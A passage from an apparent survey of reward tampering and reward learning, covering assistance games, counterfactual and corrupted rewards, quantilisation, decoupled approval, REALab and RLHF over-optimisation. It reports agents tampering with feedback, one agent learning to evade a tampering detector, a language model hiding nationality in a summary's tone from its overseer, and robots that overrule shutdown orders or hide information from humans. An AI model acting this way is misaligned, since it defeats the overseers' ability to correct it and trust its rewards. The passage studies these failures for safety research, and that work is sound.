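One way to build an uninfluenceable process is to make the intended reward a hidden fact that the agent's actions cannot change. Everitt and colleagues call this direct learning. Their main example is cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, which later writers usually call an assistance game. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define it as a game between a human and a robot. At the start, chance fixes a parameter θ that describes what the human wants, and only the human sees it. At every step both of them act, and both score the same reward

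R(s, a_H, a_R; θ),

where s is the state of the world and a_H and a_R are their actions. The robot has to infer θ from what the human does. Nobody needs to program the human to teach or the robot to learn, because both activities raise the score they share. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that there is always an optimal pair of policies in which the robot's behaviour depends only on the current state and its probabilities for θ.

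Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning infers a person's goal by assuming that the person acts as an expert working alone. The office-supplies example shows why people would do better to act differently. The human first makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot then makes 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ.

Suppose θ is 0.52, and the robot starts out treating every value of θ as equally likely. An expert working alone would make two paperclips. The robot would conclude that θ is above 1/2, estimate it at 0.75 and make 90 paperclips, for a total score of 92 × 0.52 = 47.84. If the human makes one of each instead, the robot will take θ to be 1/2 and make 50 of each, for a total of 51. Making one of each scores 0.04 less on the first move but leads to 3.2 more on the second.

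The robot can't steer this process, because chance fixed θ before the robot did anything. The robot also uses one set of beliefs for the world and the goal, so the designers don't need a consistency constraint like Everitt and Hutter's. In a causal influence diagram, every path from the human's data to a reward runs through the robot's later actions, so the robot's only possible reason to influence the data is to make it more informative about θ. Everitt and colleagues add three conditions: the data must not directly change the state of the world, it must not carry information about how the world works, and the rewards must not depend on it.

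In the rocks-and-diamonds gridworld, a direct learner that knows it can trust the user goes to the user tile as soon as possible, learns that only diamonds count, and starts collecting them. It has no reason to step on the setting tiles, because its reward no longer depends on them. If the designers added an untrustworthy source of advice to the board, the agent would ignore it.

### The reward function that would have been

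Counterfactual reward achieves the same independence without a hidden parameter. Armstrong and colleagues explain it with the example of an envelope. If you tell an agent to maximise whatever reward function someone puts in an envelope an hour from now, the agent can write that function itself. If you instead tell it to maximise the function someone would have put there had you never switched the agent on, it can still write its own, but doing so gives it no information about what the envelope would have contained.

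To apply this to an existing learning process, the designers choose a safe policy π_safe and define

P(R | μ) = Σₕ P(h | π_safe, μ) × P(R | h).

For each environment, the agent works out which histories the safe policy would have produced and what the learning process would have output given those histories. The agent's real actions don't appear in the formula, so using it makes any learning process uninfluenceable.

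In rocks and diamonds, the safe policy could be to walk to the user and stay there. An agent that has explored the board knows what the user tile does, so it can predict that the settings would have ended up at their intended values under this policy. It maximises the reward function those values define. It doesn't need to visit the user first, and it gains nothing by flipping the settings.

Armstrong and colleagues tested the idea on a small board. The agent started with money to its north, a stethoscope to its south, the father one square to its west and the mother two squares to its east. Reaching the money earns 10 if banking is the right career, reaching the stethoscope earns 1 if medicine is, and each move costs 0.1. The safe policy was to walk straight to the mother, so they counted her answer as correct. They trained a standard agent and a counterfactual one by ordinary reinforcement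 learning, 1,000 times for each set of beliefs about the parents.

| What the parents will say | What the standard agent learns to do | Its true reward | Counterfactual agent's true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Ask the mother, then take the money | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Avoid both parents and take the money | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Unknown and independent | Ask the father, who is nearer | 2.45 | 5.0 |
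| Unknown, but both the same | Ask the father | 5.2 | 5.2 |

When the parents' answers are independent, the counterfactual agent outperforms the standard agent partly because the experimenters defined the mother's answer as correct. The case where both parents would say "doctor" is stronger evidence, because the standard agent expects a reward of 4.9 from a plan that actually earns −0.1. It can keep expecting this only by never asking a question whose answer it could predict.

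The counterfactual agent has to predict what would have happened if it had followed the safe policy. Everitt and colleagues argue that it can learn to do this from experience if the user's updates have stable causes that work the same way in the actual and counterfactual worlds. But it may ignore a correction that the user would not have made under the safe policy. This is a serious drawback because people often correct a machine in response to something it has just done. Armstrong and colleagues concede that a process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. To avoid that, the designers have to settle a great deal in advance, including what counts as "asking" and who counts as a "parent".

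### When the robot misreads the human

A direct learner needs a likelihood, which is a rule for how probable each piece of human data would be under each possible goal. The designers have to supply this rule, because the learner never sees the goal or the reward and so can't learn the rule from experience. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest deriving it from the assumption that people act rationally, with some noise. In the usual version, Boltzmann rationality, the probability of an action grows exponentially with its value. Everitt and colleagues point out that this assumption does not describe data the agent has tampered with, because a corrupted message need not look like rational behaviour.

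The wrong likelihood can make a robot impossible to correct even in a very simple task. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, have a human and a robot take turns placing blocks. Two blocks already stand one on top of the other, and the human wants either shape A or shape B. For A, the next block must go at the side. For B, it can go at the side or on top, since B needs both. Let b be the robot's initial probability for A. The robot assumes that the human acts as an expert working alone, who would always choose the side for A and would choose it half the time for B. When the human puts a block at the side, the robot's probability for A rises to

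b / (b + (1 − b)/2) = 2b / (1 + b).

If b is less than 1/3, the result is still less than 1/2, and the robot completes shape B. If the human puts the block on top, the robot also completes B. A human who wants A cannot prevent this, and the robot does no better if it assumes that the human is more rational.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac replace the lone expert with a human who knows that the robot is watching. If this person wanted B, they would put the block on top, because that leaves no doubt. The robot can therefore take a block at the side to mean A, whatever it believed before. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that this reasoning gives an optimal solution for a class of games in which every goal has its own distinguishing action. However, the robot will wrongly infer A if a person wants B, doesn't know the convention and happens to start at the side.

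Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, considers an error in the reward formula. A human advises a robot, and the robot decides whether to take the advice. The parameter θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The robot can choose a safe action worth 1 or a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, which gains 2 if θ is 0 and loses 50 if θ is 1. There is a 10 per cent chance that a programmer got a sign wrong, in which case the robot calculates 2 + 52θ instead. The faulty robot then rates the risky action above the safe one for both values of θ, so nothing the human conveys about θ can change its choice. In 5 per cent of cases the sign is wrong and θ is 1, so the robot loses 50, for an average loss of 2.5 across all cases. Advice cannot make up for that loss, because the most anyone can gain in this game is 2.

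An off switch that the robot is free to ignore doesn't help, because the faulty robot expects to do better by carrying on. If the designers hard-wire the robot to obey the switch, the human can recommend the safe action and then order a shutdown, for an average score of 0.9. But if the robot can take a route on which the switch doesn't work, a faulty robot will take it, and the expected score is negative again.

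Earlier theorems seemed to show that a robot uncertain about its goal will accept being switched off. In the simplest version, the robot proposes an action and the human either allows it or switches the robot off. A human who never errs will allow only good actions, so the robot can't lose by asking. Carey replies that such theorems assume the robot's beliefs about θ are correct, whereas an off switch is meant for cases where something has gone wrong. Carey prefers a small shutdown module that engineers can verify separately and that works even if the rest of the system is full of mistakes. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) likewise separates obedience from the task. Its agent has several reward functions in a strict ranking, and those for safety constrain its actions before the one for the task is applied.

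The result about the off switch also depends on other assumptions. *CIRL corrigibility is fragile*, a forum post, extends the game to 100 rounds and gives the robot two actions, one worth −1 and the other worth 1. The robot proposes the bad action, and the human orders it to shut down. The robot correctly concludes that the action is bad, but stays on to propose the other one in the remaining 99 rounds. Letting the human say "wait" as well as "stop" fixes this case. Two other problems are harder to fix. If the human sometimes gives the wrong order, the robot has a reason to overrule orders it considers mistaken. If questions take up the human's time, the robot will ask fewer of them. Once it has learned all it can about the human's wishes, it gains nothing by asking.

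*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) records a debate over whether it is good or bad for a robot to ignore an order. It is good if the order is wrong and the robot is right, as when a toddler tells a self-driving car to stop on a motorway. But a robot with a bad likelihood can be just as confident as one with a good likelihood, so its confidence doesn't show whether it is right.

### Asking by hiding

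Even with a correct model of the human, the robot can do harm by seeking information, in the extreme case by interrogating the user by force. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024) found a less overt case in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, where they dropped the assumption that both players can see the whole state of the world. They asked whether an assistant that fully shares the human's goal would ever choose to show the human less when it could show more without giving anything up.

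Emmons and colleagues proved that an assistant would sometimes hide information from the human it is helping, and one reason is to learn what the human wants. Suppose a person always picks the hotel with the best ratings when the ratings are visible. An assistant that wants to know whether this person cares more about price or location could hide the ratings and see which hotel they pick. This motive disappears if the human acts optimally or can tell the assistant their preferences directly. The assistant may also hide things to signal what it knows, or because a Boltzmann-rational human makes more mistakes when given all the facts. Emmons and colleagues avoid the word "deception" because a human who knows the assistant's policy can still form accurate beliefs about how likely things are, though few users would know the policy that well.

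### Assistance games at scale

For years, researchers could solve assistance games only when there were a handful of possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) studied one with about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, set in a version of the building game Minecraft. An assistant tries to help a human build a house from a blueprint that only the human can see. Each correct block adds 1 to the reward and each incorrect one subtracts 1, whoever places it.

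PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, failed at this. Early in training, most of the assistant's guesses were wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing. The best of several PPO variants built about 7 per cent of the house. Some of these variants rewarded the assistant only for its own blocks, and Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this could give it an incentive to stop the human from building so it could do the work itself.

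Their own algorithm separates predicting the goal from acting on the prediction. One neural network estimates which block belongs in each place and what the human will do next, and a search procedure uses these estimates to compare possible moves. The assistant built 27 per cent of the house and cut the number of blocks the simulated human had to place or break from 200 to 158. Real participants rated it 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate an expert helper and 4.0 for the expert. It also acted on corrections, removing the remaining misplaced blocks after a participant broke one or two.

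These experiments also give evidence about the likelihood. The designers had the blueprints, so in simulation they could train the network's guesses against the right answers, but they had to supply a model of how people build. Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight such models with recordings of five people and chose a hybrid of imitation and planning. The model based on approximate Boltzmann rationality predicted the participants' actions worst, with a prediction error (cross entropy) of about 12, against about 2 for models trained to imitate people. So the assumption that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had suggested for the likelihood did poorly even in a game with a clear blueprint, where people's goals are much simpler than in most of life.

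*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives the first efficient algorithms with a performance guarantee for assistance games that repeat over many rounds. Over time, the human and the assistant earn on average at least a fraction 1 − 1/e, or about 63 per cent, of what the best pair of fixed policies would earn. No efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger fraction unless a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is false. But the assistant sees its reward after every round, so a real machine would again have a reward signal that could be forged. The guarantee also assumes that the human's preferences, though they may change, follow a sequence fixed before play begins. It therefore doesn't cover an assistant that changes what people want, which is one of the main ways to steer a learning process. When preferences can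 respond to earlier rounds, Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove fundamental limits on learning to assist well.

Laidlaw and colleagues also outline how to train a language model this way. The moves would be chat messages, and the hidden goal would be a written description of a task. A second language model would play the user, and a third would read the description and judge whether the assistant had completed the task. An assistant that fooled the simulated user would still get a low score, but only if the judge is hard to fool. The simulated user also matters because it takes the place of the likelihood. According to *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026), developers have mostly used language models told to play a role, and nobody had systematically studied how that choice affects an assistant's ability to work with people.

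*Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) reports an experiment in which the simulated user supplied the reward turn by turn, with no separate judge. Small assistants trained this way met more of the requirements on a standard benchmark than assistants scored by an outside model, and training them took much less computing. But such an assistant can raise its reward by persuading the simulated user that all is well, which is the incentive that Laidlaw and colleagues' judge was supposed to remove.

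## Learning when some reward reports are false

A robot that is learning a fixed, hidden goal has no reason to forge its evidence, but some of that evidence may still be false. Suppose water short-circuits a cleaning robot's reward sensor, so that the robot observes the maximum reward whenever it stands in the shower. It has to work out whether the shower is a very good place to be or whether its sensor fails there. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) asked when an agent can settle such questions.

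### Two worlds that look the same

Their model, the corrupt reward Markov decision process, adds one element to the usual setting. Each state s has an intended reward R*(s) between 0 and 1. A corruption function C, which can differ from state to state, turns it into the reward the agent observes:

R(s) = C_s(R*(s)).

The corruption function C_s leaves the reward unchanged in an honest state and turns every reward into 1 in the shower. The model is the same whatever causes the corruption. The agent knows which state it is in and observes the reported reward R(s), but it never observes the true reward R*(s) or C.

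Everitt and colleagues measure an agent by its regret, which is how much less intended reward it collects than an agent that knew the truth from the start. They prove in their "no free lunch" theorem that if any intended reward function and any corruption function are possible, every agent's worst-case regret is at least half of the largest regret any agent could suffer.

The proof pairs each world with a mirror image. Replace R* with 1 − R*, and adjust the corruption function so that the observed rewards stay the same. The agent can't tell the two worlds apart, so it acts the same way in both. If it collects a total intended reward of G over t steps in the original world, it collects t − G in the mirror world. Let M and m be the highest and lowest totals that any agent could collect in the original world. The highest possible total in the mirror world is then t − m, and the agent's regrets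 are

original world: M − G

mirror world: (t − m) − (t − G) = G − m.

These add up to M − m, so at least one of them is (M − m)/2 or more. We can take the original world to be the one with the widest gap between M and m. That gap is the largest possible regret, which gives the theorem.

The robot could decide to distrust the shower and bake cakes instead. But it has no more reason to think the shower reward is false than to think the cake reward is.

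### Evidence is not enough

The theorem allows every kind of corruption, so Everitt and colleagues tested whether a few reasonable assumptions would make learning possible. They assumed that the designers guarantee correct reward reports in certain states, and that at most q of the remaining "risky" states are corrupt. They also assumed that the agent can reach any state and stay there for any length of time, and that high intended rewards are common: for any threshold between 0 and 1, the fraction of risky states with an intended reward below the threshold is no larger than the threshold.

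Even so, a Bayesian agent that treats observed reward purely as evidence about intended reward can do almost as badly as possible. Suppose there are six risky states with observed rewards of 1/6, 2/6, ..., 1, and at most two of them are corrupt. All six observations may be correct, or the state with an observed reward of 1 may really be worth 1/6 and the state with an observed reward of 1/6 may really be worth 1. Once the agent has visited all six states, it has nothing more to learn. If it settles on the state that looks best, it loses 5/6 per step in the second case. With n risky states, the loss is 1 − 1/n. A different prior might make the agent prefer a different state, but then another pair of corrupt states would mislead it in the same way.

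This example shows an important limit of the learned-goal defence. The agent would avoid a corrupt state if it could identify one, since its goal isn't to get a high observed reward. But its data don't show which rewards are false, so it fails in the same way as an ordinary reward maximiser.

### Cross-checking

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learns a state's reward only by being in that state, so no other observation can contradict a falsely high reward. The alternative, which Everitt and colleagues call decoupled feedback, is that the agent can receive information about a state's reward while it is in a different state.

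Suppose an agent can visit two states, A and B, each with an intended reward of 0 or 1, and knows that at most one of them is corrupt. With ordinary feedback, it observes a reward of 0 in A and 1 in B. With decoupled feedback, it can ask about both states from either one, and in each it receives reports that A's reward is 0 and B's is 1. The table shows which states would have to be corrupt for each possible pair of intended rewards to be true.

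| Intended rewards of A and B | Corrupt states, ordinary feedback | Corrupt states, decoupled feedback |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | None | None |
| 0 and 0 | B | A and B |
| 1 and 1 | A | A and B |
| 1 and 0 | A and B | A and B |

With ordinary feedback, the agent can rule out only the last row. With decoupled feedback, it can rule out every row but the first.

The general theorem applies when the agent can learn about each state's reward either from a state whose reports the designers have guaranteed to be true, or from more than 2q different states. In the second case, at most q of the reports are false, so the majority is right. An agent that can reach every state will then learn the whole intended reward function in finite expected time, and the Bayesian agent's average regret falls to zero. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary. In the example, q is 1 and the agent can get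 reports from only two states, which is enough because the reports agree. If they had disagreed, the agent could not have told which one was false.

Ordinary reinforcement learning meets these conditions only if there is no corruption. Everitt and colleagues think two other sources of feedback could meet them in practice. An agent can learn values from stories, which it can hear in many places and which can describe almost any situation. It can also get careful human evaluations of various situations while back in the lab, where its designers can check the equipment.

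Assistance games are a borderline case, because a robot that watches a human mostly learns about states within easy reach of the present one. Researchers had disagreed about whether such robots are immune to corrupt rewards, and the paper gives an example in which one fails. When the human is in room 2, they always appear to the robot to be trying to stay, but half the time they end up in room 1. The human may want to be in room 2 and often fail to stay, or they may want to be in room 1 while the robot misperceives their actions. The human's actions have no effect in room 1, so the robot can't learn there which explanation is right. If it considers such misperception unlikely, it will stay in room 2 permanently, possibly against the human's wishes. Fooling this robot takes a more contrived situation than fooling a reward maximiser, so assistance games may still be less vulnerable.

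All of this depends on a limit on how many states are corrupt. Without that limit, the agent can't distinguish a world with no corruption from one where every report is false in the same way.

An agent with good data may still use it badly. *Easy to Catch a Liar, Hard to Clear an Honest One* (2026) tests language models in this setting and gives them a verified record of the reward channel. The models were better at recognising a false channel than at clearing an honest one. The experiments also reproduced a known gap between knowing and doing, in which a model reasons correctly but still acts greedily.

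### Choosing at random among good states

If cross-checking is impossible, the agent can still partly protect itself by not aiming for the state with the highest observed reward. A quantilising agent, an idea Everitt and colleagues take from Jessica Taylor, visits every state, then picks one at random from those with an observed reward of at least δ and stays there.

Suppose there are N states, of which at most q are corrupt. Because high rewards are common, at least (1 − δ)N states make the list. The chance of picking a corrupt one is therefore at most q/((1 − δ)N), and any honest state on the list is worth at least δ. The agent's average intended reward is then at least

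δ × (1 − q/((1 − δ)N)).

The best threshold is δ = 1 − √(q/N), which guarantees an average true reward of (1 − √(q/N))². If one state in a thousand is corrupt, the agent loses at most about 0.06 per step, whereas the Bayesian agent could lose nearly 1.

Acting at random helps because the corrupt states that matter are the ones an optimising agent seeks out. It would not help if corruption affected states at random. An agent that usually takes the action that looks best and only occasionally a random one gains little, because it still spends most of its time in a corrupt state.

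The experiments used a grid of 25 tiles. One corrupt tile had an observed reward of 1 and an intended reward of 0. There were one, two or four goal tiles worth 0.9 each, and the empty tiles were worth 0.1 each. The table shows the average intended reward per step over 100 runs of a million steps each. Q-learning is a standard algorithm that estimates the value of each action, and softmax is a version of it that chooses actions more randomly.

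| Agent | One goal tile | Two goal tiles | Four goal tiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Softmax Q-learning | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Quantilising, δ = 0.2 | 0.38 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Quantilising, δ = 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Quantilising, δ = 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.77 |

Q-learning spent almost all its time on the corrupt tile. The quantilising agents did much better on average, but their results varied widely between runs because an unlucky agent picks the corrupt tile and stays there. All three thresholds allow the same tiles, so agents that choose evenly among them should average 0.45 with one goal tile, 0.60 with two and 0.72 with four. The agents came fairly close to this with two or four goal tiles, but fell far short with one goal tile and a high threshold, which the paper does not explain. The guarantee doesn't apply to this grid, because most of its tiles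 have low rewards.

Quantilising works best when good options greatly outnumber corrupt ones, but the agent gives up some reward even if nothing is corrupt. Everitt and colleagues describe their agent as extremely inefficient and leave a practical version to others.

Later work on language models uses a related idea. Developers often improve a model's output by generating many candidates and keeping the one that an automatic scorer rates highest, but this favours candidates that the scorer overrates. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) instead randomises the choice among several high scorers. In a synthetic test where only the top 5 per cent of scores were wrong, this earned about 10 per cent more true reward than always taking the top candidate, once there were about 50 candidates. The gain was smaller in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking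 in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), which tried the method on models that control robots. No single degree of randomness was best for both safety and task completion, and the paper calls the benefit "a modest mitigation".

### Decoupled approval

Stories and lab evaluations are hard to fit into the usual training algorithms. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) presents a form of decoupling that needs only a small change to those algorithms. The feedback concerns the agent's current state, but a different action from the one it takes.

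The feedback is a human's approval, δ(s, k), which scores how good it would be to take action k in state s. (This δ is unrelated to the quantilising threshold.) The score is meant to take long-term consequences into account, so the agent can seek the highest approval at each step without planning ahead.

One safe way to collect approval would be for the agent to describe each action and wait for a score before acting. No action could then affect its own score. But a human would have to respond before every step. Decoupled approval gets a similar result without the wait:

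1. In state s, the agent draws an action a from its policy π_θ. It separately draws a query k from the same policy.
2. The agent carries out a, which leads to a new state s′.
3. The human scores k, and the agent receives d = δ(s, k) + c(s′), where c(s′) is the amount by which the new state distorts the score.
4. The agent adjusts the parameters θ of its policy:

θ ← θ + α × d × ∇ log π_θ(k | s).

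Moving θ along the gradient ∇ log π_θ(k | s) makes k more likely, and α sets the size of the step. A high score therefore makes the agent more likely to do what it asked about, even if it did something else.

To see what tampering does to this rule, take the average of the update:

E[d × ∇ log π_θ(k | s)] = E[δ(s, k) × ∇ log π_θ(k | s)] + E[c(s′)] × E[∇ log π_θ(k | s)].

The distortion splits off into a separate product because it depends on a, and the agent drew a and k independently. The last factor is zero because the probabilities of all the possible queries always add up to 1. Making some queries more likely makes others less likely, and the changes cancel out on average. This leaves the update the agent would have made with no corruption.

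Uesato and colleagues give an example with two actions. The human gives the useful one a score of 1 and the tampering one a score of 0, but tampering adds 10 to whatever score the agent receives. Suppose the agent tampers half the time:

| | Average score for the useful action | Average score for tampering |
|---|---|---|
| Agent asks about the action it takes | 1 | 10 |
| Agent asks about a separately drawn action | 6 | 5 |

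Tampering inflates both scores equally in the second row, so the useful action keeps its lead of 1.

The independence is easy to lose. Uesato and colleagues also built a version based on Q-learning, and in its simplest form it often learned to tamper. The policy changes during training, and when it favours tampering, the agent both tampers and asks about tampering more often, so inflated scores tend to go to queries about tampering. The remedy is to make smaller updates for queries that the agent is more likely to ask. Uesato and colleagues ran each version 100 times on the two-action example and counted the runs in which the agent preferred the useful action more than 80 per cent of the time. This happened in 98 per cent of runs with the correction, 15 per cent without it, and none with ordinary approval.

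They also generated 1,000 small random environments in which the distortions were larger than the rewards. The policy-gradient version, which uses the update rule above, earned at least 80 per cent of the approver's own reward in all of them. The same algorithm without decoupling did so in 35 per cent of them.

### Tests in REALab

*REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a harder test in a simulated three-dimensional environment, where tampering is a physical act and there is no protected channel for feedback. The environment stores the agent's feedback as the distance between two blocks, which the agent can push, carry or throw. Moving one block falsifies the next reading, while moving the other falsifies the next reading and every later one.

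In the main task, small apples are worth 1 each. A large apple behind a locked door is worth 10 and ends the episode, so the agent should gather the small apples first. Uesato and colleagues counted an episode as tampering if the reading was ever off by more than 10.

| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
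| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Standard, with secure rewards | 6% | 14.8 |

The last row gives a benchmark from an agent that had nothing to gain from moving the blocks but still disturbed them in 6 per cent of episodes. Decoupled approval with policy gradients matched that rate.

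However, the ordinary approval agents, which didn't use decoupling, already showed most of the improvement over standard reinforcement learning. They didn't plan ahead, so they gathered apples and picked up a block only when they happened to pass one. Decoupling removed much of this remaining tampering. In a second task, every approval agent tampered in at most 3 per cent of episodes, with or without decoupling, but the approver in that task had learned to disapprove of tampering.

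The penalty for detected tampering failed because the agent learned to evade the detector. The detector stopped 98 per cent of episodes with a standard agent that had not trained against it. An agent that did train against it learned to move the two blocks alternately, a little at a time, and tampered undetected in 46 per cent of episodes. Decoupled approval doesn't need the approver to recognise tampering, and in the main task the approver did not try to.

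The approver was a neural network that had learned the task from secure rewards. Training took about 100 million steps, and no human could supply that much feedback. People may also find decoupled queries harder to judge, because they have to imagine the results of an action that the agent didn't take.

### What the corruption must look like

The proof assumes that tampering adds the same amount to the score of every query. Some assumption of this kind is necessary, because the agent would learn nothing if tampering replaced every score with a constant. But Uesato and colleagues consider theirs too strong for many real settings. It fails for what they call self-aggrandising actions, which raise the score only for queries about those same actions. One example is an assistant persuading its user that persuasion is good. They suspect that the method still works if the agent rarely tries such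 actions, but they have not proved it.

REALab doesn't test this weakness well. Its block readings don't fit the assumption exactly, but Kumar and colleagues note that the blocks can't permanently raise the feedback for particular actions only. Tampering is also unusually separate from the task. An agent can collect apples without finding the blocks, and in some experiments the researchers had to move the blocks closer before agents found them. An assistant that talks to its user all day has far more chances to influence the feedback. Kumar and colleagues therefore treat REALab as a minimum test, where failure is a serious warning but success doesn't show that a method is safe elsewhere.

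Decoupled approval needs only an assumption about the general form of the corruption, so the agent doesn't have to know how large the distortions are or which states cause them. An assistance game, by contrast, needs an accurate likelihood.

### Language models

Nobody appears to have published a test of decoupled approval itself on a language model. The closest work is *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), which describes decoupled approval as similar to its own method but dependent on stronger assumptions. The agent in *MONA* also maximises approval one step at a time, but it doesn't draw a separate query. The overseer scores each action by how promising it looks rather than how it turns out.

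In one experiment, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model rewrote a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the application based on the rewritten text. The researchers arranged the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while cash flow did so only 70 per cent of the time. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to encode the nationality in the tone of its summary, for example by describing the same finances more negatively. The model trained with MONA did not learn to do this.

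Farquhar and colleagues then tried a source of approval that they call conceptually related to decoupled approval. A frozen copy of the model finished the task, and its result served as the approval for the summary. The model again learned to write summaries whose tone influenced the frozen copy. This is evidence against approval based on outcomes, but not direct evidence against Uesato and colleagues' method, in which the approver judges a proposed action without anyone carrying it out.

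Neither method stops a single answer from getting approval it doesn't deserve. Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) demonstrate a form of this in *Alignment Tampering*, using the usual way of training language models, where judges compare a model's own answers. They deliberately trained a model to give good answers that mentioned "AI" and poor answers that didn't. GPT-4.1, standing in for human judges, preferred the better answers but did not favour the word itself. Reinforcement learning on these preferences still raised the share of answers containing the word from 19 to 100 per cent. Drawing the query separately would not help, because the unwanted word is part of the answer the judge scores.

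## Reward models trained on human judgements

Developers of language models already use learned reward functions on a large scale. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of a language model's answers, and a second neural network, the reward model, learns to predict which answer they will prefer. Developers then use its predictions as the reward for training the language model.

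RLHF is cruder than Dewey's value learner because it learns a single reward function instead of a weighted pool of candidates. Training then pushes the language model (the policy) towards outputs that score highly under that function. The score is the observed reward, so any error in it is reward corruption.

### From comparisons to a reward

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) describes the usual pipeline, which starts with a policy π_sft already trained on examples of good answers. This policy writes two answers to each prompt, and a person picks the better one.

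The reward model R gives each answer y to a prompt x a score. The Bradley-Terry model turns two scores into a probability that a person will prefer the first answer:

P(y₀ preferred to y₁) = 1 / (1 + exp(R(x, y₁) − R(x, y₀))).

Equal scores give 50 per cent, a lead of one point gives 73 per cent, and a lead of two points gives 88 per cent. Training adjusts the reward model to reduce the average of

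loss = −log P(chosen answer preferred to rejected answer).

The loss is 0.13 if the reward model scores the chosen answer two points higher than the rejected one, and 2.13 if it scores the chosen answer two points lower, so confident mistakes add the most to the loss.

Reinforcement learning then trains the policy π to maximise

R(x, y) − β × log[π(y | x) / π_sft(y | x)].

The second term penalises the policy for making an answer more likely than it was at the start. Averaged over the policy's answers, the logarithm is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the policy has moved from π_sft. The policy that maximises this objective gives each answer a probability proportional to

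π_sft(y | x) × exp(R(x, y) / β).

If the reward model overrates an answer by β, that answer becomes about 2.7 times as likely as it should be, relative to the others. The penalty keeps bad answers rare if they were very rare to begin with, but it does not correct the reward, as *Controllable AI* (2026) also points out.

### The case for learning the reward

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) argues for training reward models on human judgements based on two assumptions. It assumes that a machine can learn people's intentions accurately enough and that, for many tasks, judging a result is easier than producing it. If both hold, people can train agents to do tasks they can't do themselves and whose goals they can't write down. They can also test the reward model separately from the policy.

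Reward modelling removes many of the errors in hand-written rules. A person comparing videos of the Lego-flipping robot arm, for example, would have preferred the one with the stacked blocks. Leike and colleagues also argue briefly that a correct reward function exists for any task an agent can do acceptably, since the function can reward the agent only if its history belongs to the set of acceptable histories. Their argument doesn't show that a neural network can learn such a function from a practical amount of data.

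A learned reward model has errors that a policy can exploit. Leike and colleagues call the uncertainty over whether designers can prevent this in practice "possibly the greatest weakness of reward modeling". Tampering also remains possible, including tampering with the feedback used to train the reward model. A policy that only writes text during training can't reach the reward model's code, but an agent with access to the computers used for training might.

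### Over-optimisation

Optimising a policy hard against a reward model keeps raising the model's score, while the true quality of the answers first rises and then falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human judgements was too expensive, so they replaced people with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. They used its labels on 100,000 comparisons to train smaller reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, then optimised policies against the smaller models and checked the results with the gold one.

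They used both reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling, which keeps the highest-scoring of n answers. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score follows

best-of-n: d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: d × (α − β × log d),

where α and β are constants fitted to the data (this β is not the strength of the penalty). Under the best-of-n formula, quality peaks at d = α/(2β) and is back at its starting level at twice that distance. Under the other formula, it peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1) and is back where it started at about 2.7 times that distance. Beyond those points, the policy is worse than if nobody had optimised it at all.

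Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to 60,000. Larger reward models and more data gave better gold scores, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models did little better than chance. The KL penalty worked like stopping training early. It didn't improve the gold score a policy reached at a given KL distance, although this may depend on the training settings.

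Random error in the reward model can't explain the fall. If the score is true quality plus independent noise, and the two follow bell curves of equal width, then half of any gain in the score is real, and quality still rises with the score, but more slowly. Gao and colleagues mainly attribute the fall to answers unlike any in the training data. For example, if the longer answer was better in every training comparison, the reward model may keep raising its score as answers get longer. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, explains that a reward model accurate on the original answers may not be accurate on the answers an optimised policy produces.

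Some later methods train the policy directly on the comparisons, without a reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits these methods when GPT-4 judges quality, so removing the reward model doesn't avoid overoptimization.

More comparisons help, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. With M comparisons and a limit K on the KL divergence, the best achievable gain grows roughly as

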